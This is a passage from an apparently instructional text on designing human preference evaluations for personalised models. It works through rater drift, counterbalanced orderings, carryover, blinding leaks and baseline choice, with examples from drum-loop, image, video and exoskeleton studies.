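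In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Removing inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of the requests. This suggests that inconsistent annotators tend to give more tolerant ratings, so the effect of their inconsistency will not simply average out.

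High ratings can produce apparent consistency, because an annotator who rates nearly every request close to 100 has little room to differ by 15 points. Removing people at random would also reverse some close majorities, so inconsistency may not account for the whole 18.6%.

Ghafouri and colleagues discuss several objections to their argument. One is that existing statistical methods can already handle inconsistency, for example by estimating each annotator's reliability. They answer that a better noise model cannot recover a preference that never existed. Another is that the annotators may not have been paying attention. But inconsistencies varied with the wording and type of content, and also appeared among people who passed attention checks.

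An unstable preference can still be useful. Someone who chooses answer A over answer B in 75% of situations has a weak preference for A, and a model can reasonably learn from it. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for constructed preferences, but not for choices people make without holding a view or choices that depend on which option came first.

They also concede that nobody yet knows whether filtering out inconsistent labels produces a better reward model. Their results show that some labels are not repeatable, but not how common such labels are in commercial training data or how much harm they do.

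Lambert's *Lecture 8*, part of a course on RLHF, already teaches that preferences drift during and after labelling and depend on context. It still presents preference data as useful, because people can often judge which of two answers is better even when they couldn't write a good one themselves.

### Which preference should the model match?

If a person's taste changes during a session, someone has to decide which version the model should learn. The listener in the earlier table prefers busy loops at first and sparse ones later. A model that plays only busy loop A would please them 80% of the time at the start but 40% at the end. A model that plays only sparse loop C would please them 40% of the time at the start and 80% at the end.

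The early preference is the one the person brought to the session. Scoring the model against it avoids crediting the system for shifting a listener's taste toward its own output, which matters if the aim is to test how well the model learned. Early ratings also come before fatigue sets in, but they may be the least settled, because the person has heard few examples and is still getting used to the task.

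Later ratings draw on more experience and are closer in time to when the person will next use the model. If the person has worked out what they want while rating, as a labeller does when refining a category, their earlier answers are partly mistakes by their own standards. But people may also simplify their decisions because they are tired. Keswani and colleagues note that the participants who came to rely on fewer features might have been settling on what mattered to them or just saving effort, and it is impossible to tell which from their choices alone.

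Averaging is best if the ratings differ only through noise, since random errors tend to cancel. If the person's taste has really changed, the average may describe a taste they never had, but it can still be a useful hedge. A model that plays loops A and C equally often would please the listener in the table 60% of the time under either the old taste or the new one. Playing only loop C gives a higher expected like rate if the new taste is more likely than not to last. A retest some days later would help show whether it does.

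A considered preference is one that a person supports after seeing their inconsistent answers and thinking about why they gave them. Keswani and colleagues suggest asking people to explain their choices, because this could help distinguish a new moral view from a lapse of attention. Explaining takes more time, and the discussion may create a preference the person did not have before. People also do not always describe their decisions accurately. When participants who finished all five sessions reported how important each feature was to them, their answers sometimes differed from the weights inferred from their choices.

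The right target depends partly on the stakes. For a drum program, asking listeners to justify their likes would be a lot of trouble for little benefit, and the taste they have after a rest is a reasonable target. For kidney allocation, a mistaken preference could affect who receives a transplant, so it is much easier to justify the extra work of finding out why people changed their answers.

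## What do random order and blinding remove?

During the evaluation phase, the experimenter controls the order of the items and what the rater knows about them. A suitable order stops most drift during the phase from favouring one model. Blinding means that the rater, and where possible the experimenter, does not know which model made an item. This stops their hopes and expectations from favouring one model. No design of the evaluation phase can undo a change in the rater's taste that happened before the phase began.

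### Sixty items in different orders

Suppose a rater judges 60 items, 30 from model A and 30 from model B, and the models are equally good. The rater grows more lenient, so the chance of a like climbs by 15 percentage points in a straight line from the first item to the last. There are 59 steps between 60 items, so each step adds 15/59, or about 0.25 points. The false gap between the models then depends only on where their items fall on average:

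false gap = 15/59 × (average position of B's items − average position of A's items)

If the rater hears all of A's items first, the average positions are 15.5 for A and 45.5 for B. The false gap is 30 × 15/59, or about 7.6 points in favour of B. With a single rater, nobody would notice, because the difference between two sets of 30 yes-or-no ratings has a standard error of about 13 points. With 25 raters who all hear A first, the standard error falls to 2.6 points but the false gap stays at 7.6. The gap is now nearly three standard errors, so a researcher would probably report that B is better.

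Strict alternation (ABAB and so on) leaves a much smaller false gap of one step, or 0.25 points, because each B item comes one place after an A item.

A random shuffle, as in the drum-loop test, gives both models the same average position in the long run, but a particular shuffle may favour one of them slightly. The numbers 1 to 60 have a variance of 60 × 61/12 = 305, so the standard deviation of the false gap over all possible shuffles is

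15/59 × √(305 × (1/30 + 1/30)) ≈ 1.1 points

About one shuffle in 20 produces a false gap of more than 2.2 points in either direction, which is much less than the 13 points of ordinary noise in one person's ratings. If 25 raters each get their own shuffle, the standard deviation of the average false gap falls from 1.1 points to about 0.2, but it stays at 1.1 if they all share one shuffle.

Repeating the order ABBA removes a straight-line drift completely. In the first repeat, A is in positions 1 and 4 and B is in positions 2 and 3, so both pairs add up to 5. The sums are also equal within each later repeat, so after 15 repeats both models have an average position of 30.5.

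The cancellation is exact only when the drift is linear, but a smooth curve adds little error. If the same 15-point rise grows with the square of the number of steps taken, slowly at first and then faster, the false gap is still below 0.01 points. A sudden change adds more error. If the rater is 30 points too generous on the first item and accurate afterwards, A gains a full point, which is another reason to discard a few warm-up ratings.

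ABBA order is predictable. After the first item, items from the same model come in pairs, and an attentive rater might notice. A compromise is to group the items in fours, two from each model, and shuffle within each group. The standard deviation of the false gap is then about 0.1 points.

### Carryover from one item to the next

Carryover is the effect of one model's output on the rating of the next output shown. Assimilation and contrast can both produce it. It biases a comparison if the two models' outputs affect the next rating differently and one model's outputs are affected more often.

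Suppose B's loops are so loud that the next loop, from either model, sounds dull, which lowers its like rate by 4 percentage points. The table shows the false gap (B's like rate minus A's, in percentage points) from drift and carryover separately.

| Order | From the 15-point drift | From the 4-point carryover |
|---|---|---|
| All of A, then all of B | +7.6 | −3.9 |
| ABAB throughout | +0.25 | +3.9 |
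| Random shuffle of all 60 | 0 on average (SD 1.1) | +0.1 on average (SD 0.5) |
| Random within each group of four | 0 on average (SD 0.1) | +1.0 on average |
| ABBA throughout | 0 | 0 |

Alternating the models handles drift well but carryover badly, because nearly every A item follows a B item and no B item does. Shuffling within groups of four has the same problem to a lesser degree, because it switches between models more often than a full shuffle does. In the repeated ABBA order, 15 items from each model follow a B item, so carryover lowers both models' ratings by the same amount. A separate full shuffle for each rater handles both drift and carryover well enough for most experiments, and nobody can predict the order.

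Carryover is harder to remove when it depends on both the current item and the one before it. Suppose contrast arises only between neighbouring items from different models, so that a B item gains 4 points after an A item and an A item loses 4 points after a B item. In a shuffle or an ABBA order, half of each model's items follow the other model, so B gains 2 points on average and A loses 2, which leaves a false gap of 4 points.

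This kind of contrast is more likely to exaggerate a real difference than to create one. It matters because users will normally hear the trained model on its own, without weaker loops in between. An experimenter can estimate the contrast by playing items in runs of five or ten from one model and comparing the first item after each switch with the later ones. The experimenter can also play the same unrated loop before every rated one, so that each rated loop follows the same sound. This adds about eight minutes for 60 loops of eight seconds.

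### Drift that affects one model more than the other

A balanced order removes drift from the comparison only if the drift is the same for both models. Suppose listeners would like 40% of either model's loops at the start of the evaluation phase. During the phase they come to like A's style more, so A's rate rises steadily by 15 points while B's rises by only 5. If each model's loops are spread evenly over the phase, A averages 47.5% and B 42.5%. This 5-point gap appears whether the experimenter shuffles the loops or repeats the order ABBA.

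This could happen if the final critic's loops share a style that raters come to like with repetition, or one that becomes tedious by the twentieth example. It could also happen if tiredness lowers ratings of long or complicated items more than ratings of simple ones.

The 5-point difference may not be an error. The two models were equally popular at the start, but A's loops really were 10 points more popular by the end, and the average describes neither moment. Comparing the models in each half of the phase would show the gap widening, and a statistical model with a separate position term for each model would show it more precisely. But one rater gives only 15 items per model in each half, so detecting a change of this size would take a group of raters.

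### Latin squares and Williams designs

With more than two models, shuffling still balances their positions on average, but a planned order can put each model in each position equally often. Suppose four raters each hear one item from each of four models: the initial critic (A), the critic halfway through training (B), the final critic (C) and one trained by somebody else (D).

| Rater | Simple Latin square | Williams design |
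|---|---|---|
| 1 | A B C D | A B D C |
| 2 | B C D A | B C A D |
| 3 | C D A B | C D B A |
| 4 | D A B C | D A C B |

In a Latin square, each of the four models appears once for each rater and once in each position, so any drift that all four raters share cancels out. In the simple square, however, B comes directly after A for three raters and never directly after C or D, so any effect A has on the rating of the next item falls almost entirely on B.

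A Williams design is a Latin square that also balances how often each model comes directly after each other model. In the right-hand column, this happens exactly once for every pair, in each direction. One square is enough when the number of models is even. An odd number needs two squares, so three models take six different orders.

*Multivariate Analysis of Data From Crossover Clinical Trials* calls such a design balanced for first-order carryover, meaning carryover from the item immediately before. In a strongly balanced design, each model also follows itself as often as it follows each other model. The experimenter can achieve this by repeating the last model in each row, so that A B D C becomes A B D C C. Without the repeat, no one hears the same model twice in a row, so the test can't measure the effect of doing so.

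For a longer session, the program can play each rater a whole set of rows in random order. The last item of one row and the first item of the next then become neighbours too, so the program should also count these pairs if carryover is a serious worry.

In *Response drift across frontier large language models*, Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026) used a balanced Latin square on a large scale. The "drift" in their title is the distance between a model's answer and an expert's, not a change in the rater. Each of 47 people rated ten language models' answers to 62 questions, for a total of 620 ratings per person. The researchers asked them to rate no more than 60 answers per session, so each person needed at least 11 sessions, usually spread over several weeks.

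The researchers argue that the Latin square spread any remaining fatigue evenly over models and questions. The balance is only approximate, because a square for ten models needs raters in multiples of ten and there were 47. The square also balances positions across the whole group, not for each rater. If one person was in a bad mood for a week, the answers they rated that week received lower ratings, and only the number of raters limits the effect on the results.

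### Why a test for carryover is a poor guide

Medical researchers have long experience with carryover because of crossover trials, in which each patient tries two treatments in turn. Half the patients receive treatment A first and half receive B first. *Design issues in crossover trials involving patients with Parkinson's disease* describes the results with separate terms for treatment, period and carryover. In a slightly simplified form, with the patients' usual level left out, the average results are:

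| Group | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | a | b + p + c_A |
| B, then A | b | a + p + c_B |

Here a and b are the effects of the treatments, p is any general change between the periods, and c_A and c_B are what each treatment leaves behind. Subtracting B's result from A's in each group and averaging the two groups gives

a − b + (c_B − c_A)/2

The period term p has disappeared, just as drift disappears from a balanced rating session. Half the difference in carryover remains.

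A researcher can check for carryover first. *Clinical trial of insulin-like growth factor-1 in Phelan-McDermid syndrome* explains the usual method. The trial's researchers added each patient's results from the two periods and compared the totals between the groups. Both groups received both treatments, so on average the totals differ only by c_A − c_B.

But the totals also include lasting differences between people. If patients differ from each other twice as much as one patient's results vary from one period to the next, the estimate of the carryover bias has three times the standard error of the estimated treatment difference. The check can then easily miss a bias large enough to mislead. The Phelan-McDermid trial had only ten new patients. With five in each group, a test at the usual 5% level would reliably detect only carryover that shifted the totals by about two standard deviations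 or more.

Some researchers test for carryover before choosing their analysis. If it is significant, they discard the second period and compare the groups on the first. Otherwise, they use both periods. *A double-blind placebo-controlled cross-over clinical trial of DONepezil In Posterior cortical atrophy*, a trial of a dementia drug, applied this rule to each outcome separately. Carryover was significant for a simple calculation test, so the researchers analysed only the first period for that outcome, but they used both periods for a letter-cancellation test.

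The statistician P. R. Freeman showed in 1989 that this two-stage rule produces too many false positives. The totals include the first-period results, so if one group happens to do unusually well in the first period, its totals are high, which looks like carryover. Researchers following the rule then rely on the first-period results alone, which contain that chance difference.

For example, suppose there is no carryover and no difference between the treatments, and patients differ from each other as much as before. The researcher tests for carryover at the 10% level and for a treatment effect at the 5% level. About 46% of the trials that fail the carryover check will then show a "significant" treatment effect. Over all trials, the false-positive rate is about 9%, nearly double the intended 5%.

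Adding a carryover term to the analysis doesn't fix the design either. *A note on misspecification in general linear models with correlated errors* reports simulations in which an analysis with period and carryover terms had no more power than a plain comparison of the first periods. It also points out that carryover in a two-period trial cannot be identified without further assumptions, and recommends the design only when researchers already know that carryover is trivial.

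A person rating 60 shuffled loops switches between models about 30 times, whereas a patient in a two-period crossover trial switches treatment only once. Experimenters can therefore order the items so that carryover is spread evenly across the session. They should choose the analysis before they see any ratings.

### Side by side or one at a time

Shuffling two models' outputs spreads a change in the rater's standard evenly across both models. A side-by-side comparison cancels the change within each judgment, because the rater applies the same standard to both outputs. But the rater may then favour one position, such as the output on the left or the one shown first.

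Suppose two models are equally good and a rater picks the item on the left 60% of the time. A model always shown on the left wins 60% of its comparisons. If the program tosses a coin for every pair, the model wins 50% on average, but over 30 pairs an uneven split between left and right typically shifts this by about 1.8 points either way. If the program puts each model on the left in exactly 15 pairs, the bias cancels. A few pairs with both items from the same model would also measure the bias directly, since any preference for one side must then come from position or chance.

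*RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a training method for models that write video scripts. Five doctoral students compared 60 pairs of scripts, one from the new method and one from a standard version, with three students judging each pair. Every student saw the new method's script first in exactly half of their pairs. A majority preferred the new method in 38 pairs and the standard one in 13, and nine pairs were undecided.

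Tian and colleagues also had two language models judge nearly 600 pairs in both orders, and over 80% of the preferences stayed the same. Up to a fifth of the judgments may therefore have depended on the order, although some would probably have changed on a second reading anyway. This figure does not measure how strongly order affects people, who are harder to test in the same way because they may remember the first reading.

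Reading two complete scripts before choosing strains a rater's memory, and the second script is always fresher. With video, the interface can help by showing both options at once. In *WORLDJEN*, Inbasekar, Rom and Shlomovits (2026) displayed two generated videos together and unlocked the voting buttons only after ten seconds. The program randomly assigned the videos in each pair to left and right, and suggested a break after every 50 pairs. Seven people gave 2,696 votes on 750 pairs from six video models.

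One rater judged all 750 pairs twice and chose the same video 89.7% of the time, whereas two different raters agreed on only 66.9% of pairs on average. Most of the disagreement therefore seems to come from differences between people rather than careless answers. However, that rater was a co-author and may have been more consistent than most.

Feng, Karkus and colleagues (2026), in *Parametric Trajectory Distillation for Few-Step Video Generation*, showed six looping clips on the screen at once, with one row of three for each model. The program balanced which model had the top row, shuffled the items and mixed two separate comparisons in each session of 20, so neither comparison came mainly at the end.

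Ten raters gave 161 votes. The new method had 45 wins, 23 losses and 14 ties against one rival, which would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.010), and 33 wins, 25 losses and 21 ties against the other (p = 0.36). The abstract gives these results as preference shares of 63.4% and 55.1%, but the second is quite compatible with no preference. Careful balancing prevents a false gap, but it cannot make up for a small number of votes. Even the first p-value is somewhat too low, because it treats the votes in that comparison as independent although each rater gave about eight of them.

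Sounds are harder to compare because two drum loops have to be played one after the other. Each pair is a small crossover trial, in which the listener hears A then B, or B then A. Carryover from the first loop affects every judgment of the second. Playing each model first in half the pairs cancels a general preference for the second loop, just as balancing the order of treatments cancels the period effect in a medical trial. But it does not prevent the forgetting that led Alain and colleagues to choose single ratings.

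Shuffling already reduces the bias from a 15-point drift to about one point for one rater, so a criterion shift is not a reason to avoid single ratings. The choice between single ratings and paired comparisons depends more on whether people can hold both items in mind, and on whether the experimenter needs to know how good the models are or only which is better.

### What blinding prevents

Raters who know which items come from the trained model may expect them to be better and hear what they expect. In a live session they may also feel loyal to the model they have just trained. They may also want to please the system's builder if he or she is sitting beside them.

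No order can remove these effects, because they belong to the model and not to a place in the sequence. If a rater recognises the trained model's items a certain share of the time, and favours the ones they recognise, then

false gap = share recognised × extra chance of a like when recognised

If a listener recognises 40% of the final critic's loops and is 10 percentage points more likely to like those, the critic's like rate from that listener rises by 4 points, whatever order the loops are played in. Averaging over more listeners does not remove this bias if most of them share it.

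Experimenters need blinding as well. In a double-blind medical trial, neither the patients nor the staff who assess them know who gets which treatment. In a rating study, a computer usually presents the items, which limits what the experimenter can reveal to the raters. But the experimenter still decides which raters were careless and which ratings to discard, and should make those decisions before learning which model made which item.

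### How blinding leaks

Removing the names does not make items anonymous. In *Evaluating Optimal Reference Translations*, Zouhar, Kloudová and colleagues (2023) asked 11 Czech speakers to grade four Czech translations of English news articles. Two translation scholars had carefully produced one translation, and an agency had supplied the other three. All four appeared side by side in a spreadsheet, and the researchers shuffled the columns so that graders would not learn to trust a particular one.

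Afterwards, the annotators reported that they could sometimes recognise a source anyway. One clue was a translator's habit of leaving foreign names in their original form. The annotators worked through 20 articles over three months, so they had plenty of time to notice such habits.

This evidence comes from a questionnaire, and the researchers did not measure how often the annotators were right or whether it affected the grades they gave. The scholars' translation received the highest average grades, as we would expect if it were better, but an annotator who had come to trust it might also have checked it less strictly.

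In Inbasekar and colleagues' video test, raters could identify one model's clips by their length. Veo 3.1 Fast produced clips of about eight seconds, and the other five models produced clips of about five. The raters did not know the names or the number of models, but the paper's claim that masking the names made it infeasible to favour a particular model is too strong. Veo came first, ahead of Kling v2.6 Pro by a margin that implies winning about 56% of their direct comparisons. Length could account for this small lead even if nobody recognised the model, because people may prefer longer clips. Trimming every clip to five seconds would have removed both the clue to Veo's identity and any advantage from length.

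Raters may also have seen the material before. Aledhari and colleagues' participants first put all 62 questions to all ten models on the companies' own websites. The researchers then removed the models' names from the saved answers, and the participants rated answers blind. A participant might well remember an answer, or at least know a model's habits, since 36 of the 47 reported using language models at least 40 times a week.

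Two models came much closer to the experts' answers than the other eight. The choice of model accounted for 52% of the variation in average scores, while automatic measures of how similar an answer was to the expert's accounted for less than 2%. Aledhari and colleagues conclude that people perceive a kind of quality that automatic measures miss. But raters who recognised the models and already had opinions about them could produce the same pattern.

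ChatGPT and Copilot ran on the same underlying model under different names, and their scores were almost identical. This is only weak evidence against recognition, because six other models also scored within about three points of them.

Live training can also undermine blinding. By the end of the learning phase, the listener has heard many loops of the kind the critic has come to favour. In the evaluation phase, only the final critic's loops sound like those, so a listener who knows that one set comes from the trained model could guess which, even without labels.

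Experimenters can remove clues to a model's identity that are unrelated to quality, such as loudness, clip length or text formatting, but not style, because style is much of what raters are judging. They can at least avoid telling raters how many models there are, or that one of them is the model they have just trained.

### Checking whether raters know the source

The most direct way to check the blinding is to play some of the items again after the last rating and ask the rater to guess which model made each one. Waiting until the end is better because a question after every item would keep the rater thinking about the source.

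With two models, a rater who guesses at random is right half the time. For one rater making 60 guesses, the standard error is about 6.5 percentage points, so a score of 60% could easily be chance. For the average of 25 such raters, it is 1.3 points, so 60% would be far above chance.

Even if raters identify the model more often than chance, that does not prove a leak, because they may be guessing from quality. Suppose the drum-loop listeners had attributed every loop they liked to the trained critic and every other loop to the untrained one. They liked 54% of the trained critic's loops and disliked 63% of the untrained critic's, so they would have been right about 58.5% of the time from their preferences alone.

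A better check looks at liked and disliked loops separately. If listeners guess the source only from their own ratings, they should attribute the same share of disliked loops to the trained critic, whichever critic the loops came from. A higher share for loops that did come from the trained critic suggests that something other than the ratings revealed the source. The check isn't perfect, because "dislike" covers both near misses and terrible loops, and the trained critic may produce more near misses.

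Raters' reasons for their guesses can also reveal clues that the experimenter can look for in the items, such as untranslated names or a cowbell sound that one model always uses. Experimenters can also compare the gap between the models among raters who guessed well and among those who guessed badly. If the two gaps are similar, recognition probably made little difference. If the gap is larger among the good guessers, they may have been biased, or they may just be better at hearing differences.

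Telling those explanations apart takes a separate experiment in which half the raters see the correct labels and half see them reversed. If raters like a loop more often when its label says "trained by you", the difference measures the effect of the belief, because the loop is the same in both groups. The study deceives some participants, so it needs ethical review and an explanation afterwards.

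## What should the trained model be compared with?

Random order and blinding make a comparison fair, but what we can conclude from it also depends on the baseline. The drum-loop study used an untrained critic, which is one of several options, and each supports a different claim.

| Baseline | What a win for the trained model supports | What the win leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The untrained model | Training improved the model for this person | Whether it learned only what nearly everyone likes |
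| A model trained on another person's ratings | The model learned something about this person's taste | Whether the other person's ratings were just noisier |
| A model trained on the same items with the ratings shuffled among them | The ratings taught the model something | Whether it learned only what nearly everyone likes |
| An altered version of the learned setting | The learned setting is better than others nearby | Whether a very different setting is better still |

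### When strangers also prefer the personalised version

The drum critic could have beaten its baseline partly by avoiding unpleasant sounds. Other personalised models can also beat a baseline without learning anyone's taste. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) describes an assistant that learns the preferences of simulated users. Participants saw two replies to the same situation, one personalised to a simulated user and one not, and picked the one that felt more appropriate. They chose the personalised reply in 62% of comparisons, even though they knew nothing about the simulated user.

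The personalised replies probably won because they were better in some general way, such as being more specific. The paper takes their win as a sign that people can detect personalisation, but these raters could not have favoured a reply for matching tastes they knew nothing about. If the assistant also won 62% of comparisons judged by its own users, that figure alone would not be evidence that it had learned their tastes.

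*PreferenceScene* (2026) presents a system that designs rooms to suit a particular person. Twenty participants read a description of a fictional person, then compared the system's rooms with those of six other systems without seeing the systems' names. They picked the new system's room as the better match for that person in 79.7% of 720 trials, and as the better design regardless of the person's taste in 80.8%. A system that ignored the person's preferences and designed better rooms could have produced the same results, though this one may well have learned the preferences. Asking two separate questions doesn't fully solve this, since participants who like a room will probably also think it suits the person described.

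### Images tuned to somebody else

Comparing a model with one tuned to somebody else controls for general quality. The image test mentioned earlier, from *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*, used this kind of comparison. The researchers trained a predictor on people's image ratings, including a new set in which each person rated 365 images on average. To tune an image to someone, a language model wrote 20 variations of a prompt, an image generator drew each one, and the predictor estimated how much that person would like the results. The best prompt was the starting point for the next round, for up to five rounds.

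The test used 18 prompts and six people whose ratings had helped to train the predictor. Each prompt produced nine images. Six were tuned to the six people, two were tuned with the generic reward models HPSv3 and Q-Align, and one was untuned. Participants saw two images at a time and chose the one they preferred, without knowing how each was made.

The researchers converted the 7,650 choices into Elo scores. On the usual Elo scale, an image that scores D points higher than another should win 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) of the comparisons between them. The last column applies this formula to the paper's scores.

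| Image tuned to | Score | Expected wins against the untuned image |
|---|---|---|
| The person judging | 1065 | 57% |
| Another participant | 1038 | 53% |
| Nobody | 1016 | 50% |
| HPSv3 | 959 | 42% |
| Q-Align | 922 | 37% |

Images tuned to the person judging them gained 49 points over untuned images, while images tuned to someone else gained 22. The 27-point difference, a little over half of the gain, comes from using a predictor of the judge's own taste. It corresponds to winning about 54% of direct comparisons with images tuned to other people.

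The paper reports that both kinds of tuned image beat the untuned one, with 95% intervals that do not overlap. The difference between the two kinds is less certain. If every pair of images appeared equally often, about 1,060 choices were between a person's own image and someone else's. With that many choices, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points, so 54% is roughly 2.5 standard errors above an even split.

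This is reasonable evidence that the predictor had learned something personal about these six people, but six is too few to estimate the size of the effect in general. For their other image-tuning experiments, the researchers chose people with divergent rating habits. If they chose these six the same way, the effect would probably be smaller between two people picked at random.

Comparing only with the generic reward models would have made personalisation look much more powerful. By the same formula, images tuned to the person judging should beat the HPSv3 images about 65% of the time. But tuning with HPSv3 made the images worse than no tuning, and the paper describes the HPSv3 images as generic and oversaturated. A fairer generic baseline would be the same predictor without information about the person. The researchers used this version to predict average ratings, but not to make images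 for this test.

*ViPer* (Salehi, Shafiei et al., 2024) found a much larger personal effect. Its 20 participants commented on 8 to 20 images, and a language model turned the comments into a list of visual features that each person liked or disliked. Participants then ranked eight images made from the same prompt, one of which was personalised to them. Guessing would put that image first 12.5% of the time. Participants ranked the image personalised to them first 86.1% of the time when the other seven were unpersonalised, and 65.4% of the time when the other seven were personalised to other people.

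Another weakness of the first figure is that seven of the eight images came from the same unpersonalised model, so the eighth may have stood out even to someone with no strong preference. Personalising all eight removes that clue.

If the seven rival images were equally attractive, a rate of 65.4% against all of them together implies about 93% against any one of them, far above the 54% in the other study. The rate was probably higher partly because the participants had described their tastes in words, which the system could follow fairly literally. Someone who had written that they love gloomy pictures might also have recognised the gloomy one as theirs. The result is therefore a poor guide to how much a model can learn from likes and dislikes.

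### Swapping models between two people

One person's critic may be better than another's in general, perhaps because that person rated more consistently. The experimenter can cancel out this difference by having both people rate both critics' output. For example, Ann might like 56% of the loops from her own critic and 50% of those from Ben's, while Ben likes 47% from his own and 45% from Ann's.

personal effect = ½ × [(56 − 50) + (47 − 45)] = 4 points

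Ann's results alone suggest a personal effect of 6 points, but 2 of those points arise because her critic is better for both listeners. The calculation also removes any difference in how strict Ann and Ben are, because each person's ratings appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign.

Personal effects of this size are hard to measure. If each listener rates 30 loops from each critic, the standard error for one pair of listeners is about 9 points. Detecting an average effect of 4 points with 80% probability would take about 40 pairs, or 80 people. The drum-loop study had 25 listeners, enough to measure a 17-point gain over an untrained critic but too few to tell how much of that gain was personal.

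### Shuffled ratings and written profiles

Training can change a model's output even if the ratings contain no information about the items. For instance, a critic may learn by accident to score some patterns highly, and these may happen to sound better than the untrained critic's choices. To test for this, the experimenter can train a copy of the model on the same items with the person's ratings shuffled among them. The copy receives the same number of likes and the same amount of training, but no information about which items the person liked.

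A single shuffle may preserve some of the original information by chance. With 80 ratings, the correlation between the shuffled and original ratings has a standard deviation of about 0.11, so the experimenter should train several copies, each on a different shuffle, and average their results.

Drift can also make this baseline misleading when researchers score models on how well they predict other ratings from the same session. Suppose a listener grows more lenient while the loops happen to become sparser. The critic may learn to predict higher ratings for sparse loops, which will help it predict the session's other ratings even though the listener doesn't care about sparseness. A full shuffle breaks the link between sparse loops and likes, so the real critic will beat the copy without having learned anything about taste. Shuffling only within blocks of about ten consecutive trials preserves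 the trend, so the copy benefits from it too.

For a practical system, it also matters whether the person could have achieved the same result with less effort. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* compares four versions of a system that designs app screens:

1. The system knows nothing about the user.
2. The system reads a preference profile that the user has written.
3. The system reads the profile, and a language model uses the same profile to choose among several designs.
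4. The system chooses among the designs with preferences learned from the user's answers to eight pairwise comparisons.

Comparing the full system only with the second version would be unfair, because choosing the best of several designs helps even if the system has learned little about the user. The third version has this advantage too, so the difference between it and the full system shows what the eight comparisons add. Pădurean and colleagues included a random answer from the same pool for a similar reason. If the random answer had done as well as the system's pick, the good result would have been due to the pool rather than the system's choice.

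### Exoskeletons and the precision of an optimum

Exoskeletons are motorised frames that people wear to help them walk. Their settings are numbers, such as how hard a motor pushes and when in each step it does so. An experimenter can therefore change a learned setting by a known amount and ask whether the wearer prefers the original, which is much harder to do with a drum critic.

Ramella, Ijspeert and Bouri (2025), in *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences*, tuned six settings for eight healthy people. For each of 12 comparisons, a participant walked on a treadmill for 20 seconds with one set of values, 5 seconds without assistance and 20 seconds with another set, then said which set was better. After a rest, participants compared the values the program had learned for them with altered versions, in random order.

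Most participants consistently chose their learned values. But for four of the eight, the validation failed when the researchers altered the rise times, which set how quickly each push builds up. Ramella and colleagues suggest that people are less sensitive to rise times when the strength and timing of the peak suit them. The result fits this explanation, because if each person made one such comparison and felt no difference, about four of the eight would choose the altered version by chance.

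The alterations were large relative to the permitted ranges. The researchers changed the peak strength by 2 newton-metres, although the program could only choose values between 5 and 8. They changed the timings by 7% of the step cycle, although the permitted ranges were only 10% wide. A preference for the learned values therefore shows only that those values are in roughly the right part of the range. The learned timing of one peak was also close to the earliest permitted time for all eight participants, so they might have preferred it even earlier.

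Smaller alterations would give a stricter test but require many more comparisons. Suppose a person's liking falls with the square of the distance from their ideal setting. If they choose the learned setting over one 7 points away 90% of the time, they will choose it over one 3.5 points away only 63% of the time. Detecting a 63% preference takes about 110 comparisons. At 45 seconds each, that is more than 80 minutes of walking, and by then the walker would be tired.

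*Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (Tucker, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) used random settings as the baseline. Its method, LineCoSpar, tuned six features of a walking pattern, such as step length and width, for six able-bodied people. Participants tried 30 patterns, compared each with the one before and could suggest changes. Six more trials then gave four comparisons between the learned pattern and random ones.

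Four participants chose the learned pattern every time, one chose it three times out of four, and one chose it only once. That is 20 wins out of 24, which would happen less than once in a thousand times if everyone had guessed. But four wins out of four is weak evidence for any one person, since guessing would produce it one time in 16.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization*, tuned a hip exoskeleton for five people at three walking speeds. After 20 learning comparisons, participants chose their learned setting over random ones 90.7% of the time. The paper gives the number of validation comparisons per run as two in one place and five in another. Five fits the results better, because five people, three speeds, two runs at each speed and five comparisons per run make 150 choices, and 136 out of 150 is 90.7%.

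The random settings that beat a learned one tended to resemble it. We would expect this if the learned settings were good, but it also shows how much the win rate depends on the baseline. Drawing the random settings from a wider range would raise the win rate without the program having learned anything more.

Neither Tucker and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues told the wearers when the validation phase began, so they could not decide to start favouring "their" setting. The blinding was only partial, because the LineCoSpar program increasingly tested walking patterns close to the one it eventually chose, which made those patterns more familiar than a random one by the end. Ramella and colleagues randomised the order but do not say whether participants knew which setting was theirs.

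Participants never walked with a setting learned for somebody else in any of the three validation tests. Ramella and colleagues found that the learned settings varied between people, but 12 noisy choices could produce different settings even for people with the same preferences. Swapping settings between participants would show whether the differences mattered to them.

### Holding out items, people, days and signals

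The drum-loop study tested both critics on new loops. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) also tests on held-out items, setting aside 50 pairs of images for each of 631 people and predicting which image the person preferred. With 50 pairs, the accuracy for one person has a standard error of about 6 or 7 percentage points, so the results are informative about groups but not individuals.

Testing a model on new items from the same session does not show whether it still works after the session. If a researcher picks the test pairs at random from all of a person's choices, the training and test sets contain the same mixture of early and late judgments. Training on the earlier choices and testing on the later ones is harder for the model, because the person's judgments may have changed in between.

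The experimenter can also test the model on people whose ratings were left out of training. *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* tested its predictor on 27 such people, using 15 of each person's ratings to estimate their taste. The most revealing test used pairs of images on which two people disagreed. A model that gives each image the same score for everyone must be right about one person and wrong about the other, so its accuracy is 50%. The personalised predictor reached 55.2% for new people and 61.4% for people whose earlier ratings it had trained on. Fifteen ratings therefore gave the predictor only a little information about a new person's taste.

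High ratings from other people don't necessarily mean that a personal model has succeeded. If strangers like Ann's drum loops as much as she does, her critic has probably learned little that is specific to her. The same result would be a success for a chatbot that must serve millions of people.

A retest on another day checks whether any advantage of the trained model lasts beyond the original session. It should include the untrained model again and check whether the gap between the two models has changed, because a listener in a better mood may like everything more.

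A retest can miss a moderate decline. If the 25 drum-loop listeners repeated their test, the difference between the two average gains would have a standard error of about 3.5 points. The retest would usually detect a drop of more than half in the gain, but not a drop from 17 points to 13.

Finally, the experimenter can evaluate the model with a measure that wasn't used in training. For a drum program trained on likes, the experimenter could let people take loops home and count how many they still use a week later. Liu and colleagues trained their exoskeleton on preferences but also took physical measurements from two or three participants. With the exoskeleton, the participants used about 15% less energy than when walking unassisted, and their heart rates were 6 to 8% lower.

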